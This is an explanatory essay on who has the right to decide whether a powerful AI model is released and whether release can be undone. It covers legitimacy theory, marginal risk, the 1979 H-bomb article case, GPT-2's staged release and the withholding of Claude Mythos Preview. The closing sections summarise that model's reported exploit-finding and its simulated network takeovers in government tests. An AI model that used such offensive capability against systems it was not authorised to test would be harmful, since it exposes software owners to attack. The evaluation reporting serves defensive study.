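# Who may decide to release a powerful AI model, and whether a release can be undone

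## What it means to release a model, and what gives someone the right to decide

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose means that one model can draft a letter, write computer code and summarise a scientific paper, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Developers make such models by deep learning, in which software passes enormous amounts of text, images or other data through layers of simple processing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the output is wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a finished model is in practice a very large file of them. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, puts the cost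 of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can spend that much, so few have such a file to release or keep.

Releasing a model means making it usable by people outside the developer, whether through access for a few selected partners or a public download. The form of release largely determines how much anyone can undo later.

### From the laboratory to the public

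Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The closed end is internal deployment, where only the developer's own staff use the model and outsiders may not know it exists. Internal use can still be extensive. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work.

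The next kind of release is hosted access. The model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider, and customers reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The weights stay on those servers. The provider can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and close accounts. It can also gate the service, which means admitting only approved people or organisations.

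With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines with no one watching, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. People often loosely call this "open source", though most such releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the weights. Solaiman reserves the label "fully open" for a release that includes everything. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) objects to sorting models into open and closed, because many options lie in between.

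Two arrangements, staged release and gated download, do not fit neatly into this order. In a staged release, the developer releases the model to more people, or releases larger versions of it, in steps, with time to observe in between. Solaiman estimates that proper research on social harms takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. In a gated download, the developer gives the file only to approved people and relies on them not to share it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce, so weights meant for some people may in effect be available to everyone.

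### What leaves the developer's hands

Each form of release gives away some mix of a service, copies of the weights, and knowledge.

A model released as a service is easy to withdraw because the provider can switch it off, though customers keep whatever they have already made with it. The provider can do this even when customers depend on the model and would be hurt by losing it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) gives an extreme example of such dependence, drawn from press reports. US forces kept using Anthropic's model Claude to process targets in Iran in March 2026, after a government-wide ban, because the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it.

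Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once they are released. The developer can ask download sites to stop offering the file, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have or stop them from sharing those copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as one-directional because a company can open a closed model later, but no one can close an open one. This is the basic case for waiting before an irreversible step. Their statement carries some extra weight because several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. They add that a host can fix its own service for every user at once, whereas a corrected set of open weights helps only those who choose to install it. Once somebody has stripped the safeguards out of one copy, that copy can also circulate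 like any other. However, the largest models take so much hardware and skill to run or fine-tune that Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from them to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

Knowledge is the least visible thing that leaves the developer. One part is the bare fact that a capability is possible, from which rivals learn that the effort will pay off. Another is how the developer built the model, which is recorded in the technical paper, training code and settings. Solaiman lists these separately from the model because they help others replicate it. The third part is the model's outputs, which other developers can collect and use to train their own models. Even a hosted service leaks knowledge. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights to itself, but outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on offer by running standard tests through the API. No one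 can recall knowledge once it is out, and an announcement is enough to let it out, even without a release.

| Form of release | Service | Copies of the weights | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | No | No, unless someone steals or leaks them | Only what the developer announces or staff disclose |
| Gated hosted access | Yes, to approved users | No | That the capability exists; some outputs |
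| Public hosted access | Yes, to anyone who signs up | No | That the capability exists; outputs in bulk |
| Gated download | Not needed | Yes, to approved users, who can pass them on | The same, plus whatever study of the weights reveals |
| Open weights | Not needed | Yes, to anyone | The same, for everyone |
| Fully open | Not needed | Yes, to anyone | All of it, with training data and code |

### A good decision and the right to make it

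Whether a company's release of a model turns out well is a separate question from whether the company was entitled to take the risk. The philosopher A. John Simmons draws a similar distinction for states in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). He argues that justifying an act or an institution means answering the objections that something else would have been better or that the thing is wrong in itself. Legitimacy is a right over particular people. In the case of a state, it is the exclusive right to impose duties on them, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. Simmons follows John Locke in holding that such a right arises from actual dealings between the state and the person, above all from free and informed consent, and that the state's good qualities cannot create it. He compares a business, which may be efficient and generous and treat its willing clients well, but gains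 no right to your custom by doing so. Giving people benefits they didn't ask for doesn't create a right over them either.

Immanuel Kant, by contrast, argued that people can enjoy their rights securely only under a common law backed by force, so everyone has a duty to live under one. In his view, the argument that justifies the state also establishes its right to rule. Simmons objects that the need for some state does not explain why I must obey this particular one, or how I injure its members if I stay out and leave them alone.

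Simmons's account does not fit AI perfectly, because a company that releases a model commands nobody but exposes people, including strangers, to whatever the model makes possible. Legitimacy here therefore has to mean something wider than it does for Simmons, the right to make a decision that binds or exposes others. A government that forbids a release does bind someone, so his account applies to it almost word for word. A developer who withholds a model would seem to need very little authority, just as a shop that declines to sell to you has taken nothing from you. That conclusion is harder to accept if the model can find the security holes in everybody's software and the company chooses who can patch theirs first.

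Whether a decision is justified is a separate question from whether it is legitimate. A legislature can pass a foolish law that it had every right to pass, and a company can make an excellent decision that it had no right to make. Many social scientists instead use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adopts that usage. Simmons rejects it because a state could then become more legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. A company could likewise become more legitimate through good public relations, which seems reason enough not to treat popularity as a right to decide.

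### Five claims to a say

Standing is a recognised claim to make, take part in or contest a decision. People arguing over AI releases appeal to five sources of standing.

Developers rarely state the argument from ownership, which is that they hired the researchers and paid for the computers, and people may publish what they have made. The argument is stronger in the United States, where courts are reluctant to allow prior restraint, a government order that stops publication before it happens. But owning something doesn't include the right to endanger others with it, and the *Singapore Consensus* describes the risks of published weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly. A defender of ownership can answer that every chemistry textbook exposes strangers to some risk, and that nobody would publish anything if each stranger had to agree first. On this view, the owner decides by default,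 and whoever wants to stop a release has to show that it adds serious danger. That seems right, though the case is stronger for a service, where a mistaken default is fairly easy to correct, than for weights. Researchers also disagree about what responsibility comes with the default. Solaiman cites work on the field of natural language processing in which about half of the researchers thought that professionals should be held responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

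The developer may also claim to know best. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that anyone whose main fear is an irreversible mistake at the frontier has good reason to want a decision-maker close to it, who can act before a dangerous capability spreads. The principle behind such claims is the philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis. Roughly, on this thesis, one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first person's directives than by using their own judgement. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, rejects the thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept an authority and as a test of a state's legitimacy. The title suggests the reason, that being smarter than someone does not by itself give you authority over them.

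Another, more practical objection is that a developer may know how a model behaves in tests without knowing how it will affect hospitals or elections. Solaiman doubts that one organisation often has expertise in all the fields needed to know this. *Final Authority in AI Governance* describes "authority without consequence", where the provider judges danger in the abstract and is badly placed to judge a particular use in a particular organisation. One reply is that somebody has to interpret the test results, and people who don't understand them aren't qualified to decide. That is fair, but it supports a developer's claim to advise and warn more than a claim to decide alone, and outside testers can also claim that advisory role. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for technical testing and auditing of frontier models and for blocking or reversing any release that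 falls short. However, a release can be reversed only if the model was offered as a service.

Users' consent, the source of authority that Simmons prefers, covers only customers who accept a model's terms. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but that leaves out most of humanity, and the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help may never have accepted any terms. Even customers who did accept them were not especially well informed, because tests before launch do not reliably predict a model's risks in the real world. In *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, a reply to Simmons, Fives argues that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice, so a decision that treats people fairly can be legitimate without their consent. Consent then lets a provider set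 terms for its own customers and gives them some claim on the provider, but it does not give the provider a right to decide for anyone else.

If the rest of the world needs a representative, a democratic government is the obvious candidate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could in time approve or refuse the deployment of high-risk frontier models based on independent tests, and require more tests or safeguards if the results don't convince them. Citizens can challenge a law in court and vote out the people who passed it, which gives them more power over the law than customers have over a company's safety policy.

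Governments are also interested parties, because they buy these models and want their own country's companies to win. In February 2026, as Abiri recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the US Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it ordinarily reserves for foreign adversaries. Abiri concludes that such matters belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on the fortitude of one chief executive. Yet in that dispute the government was pushing for fewer limits. A defender of democratic authorisation can reply that a department's demand is not a statute, and that authority comes from the lawmaking procedure and judicial review. This is a good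 reply, and it means that an official who acts without a clear legal basis cannot claim that authority. But it does nothing for people in other countries, whom the US legislature does not represent.

People in Nairobi could instead claim a say because the decision affects them. Solaiman observes that large technology companies rarely employ the people whom AI systems affect most, and wants those people to have the power to shape the systems or opt out. But being affected cannot determine who decides, because a frontier model may affect everyone and people's interests conflict. A release may harm the victim of a fraud, while a refusal may harm a patient whose doctors could have used the model. A more defensible claim is that affected people should get a hearing, though not a vote. Abiri, in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes what a serious hearing requires, including a channel that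 ordinary people can find, an impartial reviewer with access to the record, and remedies that change something. He is mostly describing hearings for people who want to challenge what an AI system decided about them. It would be much harder to hold such hearings about a release, which affects millions of people at once.

### "Someone has to decide"

In practice the developer usually decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the well-known schemes for careful release, including Solaiman's gradient, all describe choices a developer makes about its own interface. A company's internal procedure can have several steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a since-rewritten version of Anthropic's safety policy, under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on deployment, then informed the board and the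 company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

Publishing a procedure like that is better than hiding it, but Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that publication does not confer authority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* is about the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, not a release decision, but its argument applies to release decisions too. The constitution puts Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that build on Claude, and the businesses' instructions above those of users. It explains its reasons at length, and Abiri credits its writers with real seriousness. He objects that transparency does not amount to legitimacy, because being allowed to read a rule gives people no power over those who wrote it. He also sees a danger in thoroughness, because a comprehensive private document can make questions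 the public ought to argue about look settled.

He also argues that the company had an alternative. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited roughly 1,000 Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for a model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri takes this as proof that public participation is feasible. It is decent evidence that the public can help decide how a chatbot should answer questions. But a sample of Americans cannot represent users in dozens of other countries, and it is much harder to ask the public whether a model's hacking skills make it too dangerous to sell.

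Abiri himself gives the retort that someone has to decide and that Anthropic at least decides thoughtfully. Where no public body has the power to approve a release, a company with a finished model cannot avoid the choice, since doing nothing amounts to withholding the model, and a careful decision is better than a careless one. But Kant's argument about the state has the same form, and Simmons's answer to it applies equally well here. The fact that somebody must decide does not show that this company may. Deciding carefully can justify the company's choice, but that choice may be the best one available at the time and still give the company no right to keep the decision when a legislature with a proper claim wants to take it over. Abiri calls the constitution a placeholder for institutions that nobody has built yet, and admits that their form is unsettled, so such placeholders may remain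 in use for some time.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise closed developers' unilateral control over what counts as acceptable behaviour in a model, and they count it as a benefit of open weights that other people can change that behaviour. But people can do so only once the weights are released. The decision to release them is as unilateral as any other, and no later decision-maker can revisit it.

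### Marginal risk, and what to ask of a decision

Disputes about the reasons for a release are often about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around this idea to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but a search engine turns up the same explanation in ten minutes, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. If the model can also examine a novice's failed culture and identify what went wrong, and no other available tool can, the marginal risk comes from that extra help.

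Marginal risk is hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that past studies mostly had not assessed it clearly. By 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not exclude that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report also warns that small increases in risk add up even though each can look harmless, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 10%, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter capability limits for open weights than for a hosted model, because a host can still catch some misuse after launch.

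Any decision to release, withhold or withdraw a model raises four questions: who made it and by what right, why they made it, who could contest it, and what anyone could undo afterwards.

Companies have started to put their reasons for releasing a model in writing, partly because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, certain regulatory frameworks require developers to report why they went ahead with deployment. There is less detail on how anyone can contest the decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) find in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Because an untried stopping mechanism is only a claim, they would also like to see one that someone has used or tested.

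The same paper argues that when nobody can reverse a decision, people can control it only beforehand. An objection to a hosted service can still succeed after launch, but an objection to publishing weights has to succeed before they are published.

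## Secrets that others can rediscover: a magazine article in 1979 and GPT-2 in 2019

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, was preparing to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The US government got a court order to stop it, then gave up six months later because a newspaper had printed similar material. In February 2019 OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Six months later two recent graduates published a copy they had trained themselves. Neither the government nor OpenAI could stop other people from working out the secret, which limits what withholding can achieve and how long anyone can justify it.

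### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He spent about six months visiting weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, interviewing employees and figuring out how the bomb works. He and his editors thought that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. In late February the magazine sent the department the article to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

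The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quotes the government's argument that Congress meant such information to be "classified at birth". On this view, a bomb design that a writer works out himself is secret even if no official has classified it or knows it exists.

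James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times executive, pointed out that the Act forbids people to "communicate" such data but never mentions publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, a judge had held that a very similar law did not cover publication. Goodale also disputed the claim that Morland's facts became secret when he combined them. He wrote that every invention combines known facts, and that if the article was that easy to write, plenty of people around the world could do the same. But he advised against fighting this case to the end because he expected the courts to be unsympathetic.

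On 26 March Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) starts from the strong presumption against prior restraint. The Supreme Court had allowed a narrow exception for information such as troop movements in wartime. Warren then asked what the article would add to public knowledge, which people debating AI would now call a question of marginal risk. He found that it contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, but it could help a medium-sized country avoid unsuccessful approaches and move faster. The defendants argued that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later. Warren replied that time can matter a great deal, and noted that only five countries had a hydrogen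 bomb some 26 years after the first American test. He also could not see why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

His main argument was what he called the disparity of risk. A later court could correct a mistaken ruling against the magazine, though it would damage press freedom, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct.

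This is a good argument for delay, but it is easy to abuse. People can imagine how almost any piece of research might lead to annihilation, and a judge who considered only that outcome would ban all of it. Warren's version is better because he also made findings about what the article added, who could use it and how much time it might save them.

The way he reached those findings is less reassuring. He relied on written statements, with no cross-examination, and declined to appoint a panel of experts. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy, so they could not attend the closed hearing and their own lawyers could not tell them what happened there. When the magazine later asked Warren to lift the order, he replied in a classified opinion, which the defendants were not allowed to read, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United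 States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Warren did offer the magazine a chance to settle through mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, but the editors unanimously turned it down, as Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reported.

The lawsuit helped reveal the secret. The government's court filings in effect confirmed that Morland had the design mostly right, something nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to a senator, and a copy reached Charles Hansen, a California programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen wrote his own letter explaining what he had deduced about the bomb and sent copies to several newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed it on 16 September.

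The Justice Department dropped its cases the next day. Its spokesman Terrence Adamson said that Hansen had exposed the three "critical concepts" the government was trying to protect, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). The government gave up because it had nothing left to protect, but Adamson still maintained that the disclosure had injured the United States. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The editor, Erwin Knoll, complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* that the case had by then cost the magazine $150,000.

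Outsiders may not have rediscovered the secret on their own. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic laboratory scientists of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used only public information. If the officials were right, the secret was harder to deduce than it looked. But this makes little practical difference, because secrecy also fails when insiders talk.

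Secrecy can work when few people hold the knowledge and they agree to keep quiet. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb, including one reporting that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. The physicists were lucky, because withholding the graphite paper would have gained nothing if the Germans had measured correctly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite this history when considering whether the US government could classify sensitive AI research under a scheme modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, though they expect courts to presume such a scheme unconstitutional.

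### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and could often continue an opening for a page or more in coherent prose. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam. So on 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a research paper and a model about one-twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

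OpenAI called this decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It said that holding back would only limit how many organisations did so at first, and give people time to discuss what researchers should publish. In May OpenAI adopted a staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with partners who studied misuse, bias and detection.

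| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What others could do or had done |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many could train a model like the 355-million version |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
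| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Anyone could download an outside copy of the full model |

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response from academic language researchers as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Packt Hub collected similar comments from Twitter. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the work harder for other scientists to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called it a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying the work was good, withholding the model made the work look even better and stopped others from replicating it, and OpenAI got to talk about saving the world. The essay *OpenAI*, in the online magazine The Gradient, asked the laboratory to open-source the model.

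If GPT-2 really was nothing special, withholding it protected nobody, but it can't have held science back much either. The complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss, because announcing that a model may be too dangerous to publish is likely to make people want one, much as the government, by suing, had signaled to newspaper readers that Morland had got something right.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington explicitly adopted staged release. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model that was no larger than those already public. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

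Two days later, on 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and reported that the copy performed about as well as the original. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed such models to build defences against machine-written text.

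OpenAI released its own full version on 5 November. Synced (2019) lists the findings that came with it, among them that people find GPT-2's writing convincing, that others can fine-tune it for misuse, and that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A good deal of misuse could have gone unnoticed, however, because OpenAI had also found that machine-written text was hard to detect. It estimated in August that a useful detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while the accuracy of existing ones was in the low to mid 90s. A detector that mislabels 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

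Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news articles. In one group of readers, 72% judged them credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects a human working with the model and probably overstates how credible the model's output would be on its own. In a later comparison of model sizes, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which was already released, and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI said that the small gain over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full model.

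That reasoning is fair, but if a developer releases a model in small enough steps, each step will add little. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version from May, more than four times the 0.19-point gain that OpenAI cited. By November, though, the copy from Brown was the better comparison, and OpenAI's release added very little beyond it.

OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 can look exaggerated in hindsight, because its own findings give little reason to think that a full release in February would have done serious harm. But OpenAI could not have known this at the time, and it could release the weights later if it waited, whereas it could never have recalled them once they were out.

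One person can now train a model like GPT-2. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model of the same size in a day on a single rented machine, for $672. Frontier models can now write working software, and fears about them extend to biological and chemical weapons, so GPT-2's misuse record is a poor guide to what a release might do today.

### The unilateralist's curse

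As far as anyone can tell, Gokaslan and Cohen meant well, and so did the groups that had a copy and kept it private. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why good intentions are not enough when any one of several people can act alone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimated the benefits. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

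Suppose that n actors could each release a model, that the release would in fact be harmful, and that each actor wrongly judges it to be good with probability e, independently of the others. One actor holds back with probability 1 − e. All of them hold back with probability (1 − e)^n, so the release happens with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If five actors decide independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty actors, the chance is 88%.

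If the release instead needs a majority, at least three of the five must make the mistake. The chance of that is 10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5, or 0.86%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several ways of getting closer to this result. The actors can share their evidence and talk, each can treat the others' restraint as a reason to doubt their own judgement, or they can all defer to a common rule or institution.

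The arithmetic is an equally strong argument against giving many people a veto. Suppose that a release would be good and that five reviewers can each block it. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Requiring approval from a company's safety team, its board, an outside auditor and two governments would therefore probably block many good releases.

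In return, vetoes block almost all harmful releases. One gets through only if all five reviewers are wrong, which happens once in 100,000 times, compared with about once in 117 under majority rule. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, replacing majority rule with vetoes is worthwhile only when a harmful release is at least 47 times as bad as losing a good one. Warren would surely have accepted that ratio for the hydrogen bomb, but it is hard to see how anyone could have defended it for GPT-2. The ratio falls if the proposer can try again later, because a wrongly blocked release is then only delayed.

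These figures depend on the actors making their mistakes independently, and in practice they often don't. AI developers read the same papers, run similar tests and face the same commercial pressure. If all five always made the same mistakes, the harmful release would happen 10% of the time, whether any one actor could release the model alone or a majority had to agree. If they made the same judgement half of the time and judged independently the other half, the figures would be about 25% for acting alone and 5% for a majority. Shared mistakes therefore make the curse milder, but they also make voting much less effective against it, because a committee whose members all trust the same test is not much better than one member deciding alone.

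The groups that replicated GPT-2 were not independent. They talked to OpenAI, and some developers followed its example, which probably kept the full model private for longer than the simple formula would give. Influence can also make publication more likely. Once a 774-million-parameter version was public, anyone who had a larger one could reasonably think that publishing it would change little.

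The formula also treats a single release as enough to cause the harm. This is nearly true for a secret, since one small newspaper in Madison ended the government's case. But using a bomb design to do harm also requires factories and scientists, as Warren pointed out, and publication doesn't provide them. Other harms may require several releases, or one that is good enough and easy enough for many people to use. If at least two of the five actors must release for the harm to occur, its probability falls from 41% to about 8%. The probability may also be lower when the release is a hosted service, because the provider can shut it down before it does much harm.

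The curse applies only if the release is harmful, which is usually what people disagree about. In 2019 several groups held back and one went ahead, as the theory predicts for a harmful release, but the same thing would happen with a good release that most people were too cautious to make. Judging by what OpenAI reported in November, Gokaslan and Cohen may well have been right to go ahead.

### What a delay is worth

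The government needed far more authority than OpenAI did, because it forbade other people to publish what they had written. That required a statute and a judge, whereas OpenAI withheld its own work and needed little more than ownership. Even then, the court orders bound *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in Berkeley but not the Press Connection, and an American judge had no power over a physicist abroad. The right to withhold something is therefore of limited use when people the holder cannot control are able to rediscover it.

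Both secrets lasted a little over six months by coincidence, but the reasons for keeping them weakened in a similar way. When only one group can produce something, that group can keep it from everyone else by withholding it. Once five groups can produce it, each relies on the judgement of the other four. The secret may still be worth keeping then, as Warren thought it was when five countries had the bomb, because a sixth would add to the danger. After someone publishes, withholding protects only the difference between the public version and the withheld one. OpenAI had a reasonable case for waiting in February 2019 and a weaker one by the middle of August. From 22 August until November it had hardly any case based on misuse, though the extra weeks let its partners finish some research.

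Rediscovery gets faster as costs fall. Few people could spend $50,000 on an experiment in 2019, but almost any enthusiast can spend $672. The delay gained by withholding a frontier model depends on how quickly rivals catch up, including those who offer their models for download.

The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Between March and September 1979 the two sides mostly argued in court. OpenAI and its partners used their months better. They studied credibility and bias and persuaded a few other developers to think before they published, but they did not produce a detector good enough to rely on. A few months' notice helps much more with some other dangers. If a model can find security flaws in widely used software, engineers can repair flaws before the release, and nobody can exploit the repaired flaws afterwards, even if a rival publishes an equally capable model the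 following week.

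## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a company keeps a model from the public and chooses who may use it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI had also shared GPT-2 privately, but its partners only studied the model. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves, so the choice of partners mattered much more.

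### What Anthropic claimed, and who got in

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the developers don't know about, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits with no human guidance. It described three cases that developers had already fixed. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access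 into complete control of the machine.

For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. The hashes can therefore show that Anthropic had written the descriptions by April, but not that the flaws were serious.

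Anthropic ruled out general release for the time being because it had no safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first and eventually to release models of this class widely.

The access programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven named partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and to simulate attacks on themselves. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within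 90 days. The model ran only as a hosted service, so Anthropic could still cut a partner off.

Everyone outside the first group had to wait. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in that group. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need tools like Mythos Preview.

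### How dangerous was it?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed the industrial simulation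 in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10.

AISI's test networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests also give no direct evidence about Anthropic's main claim, which was about unknown flaws in real, heavily used software.

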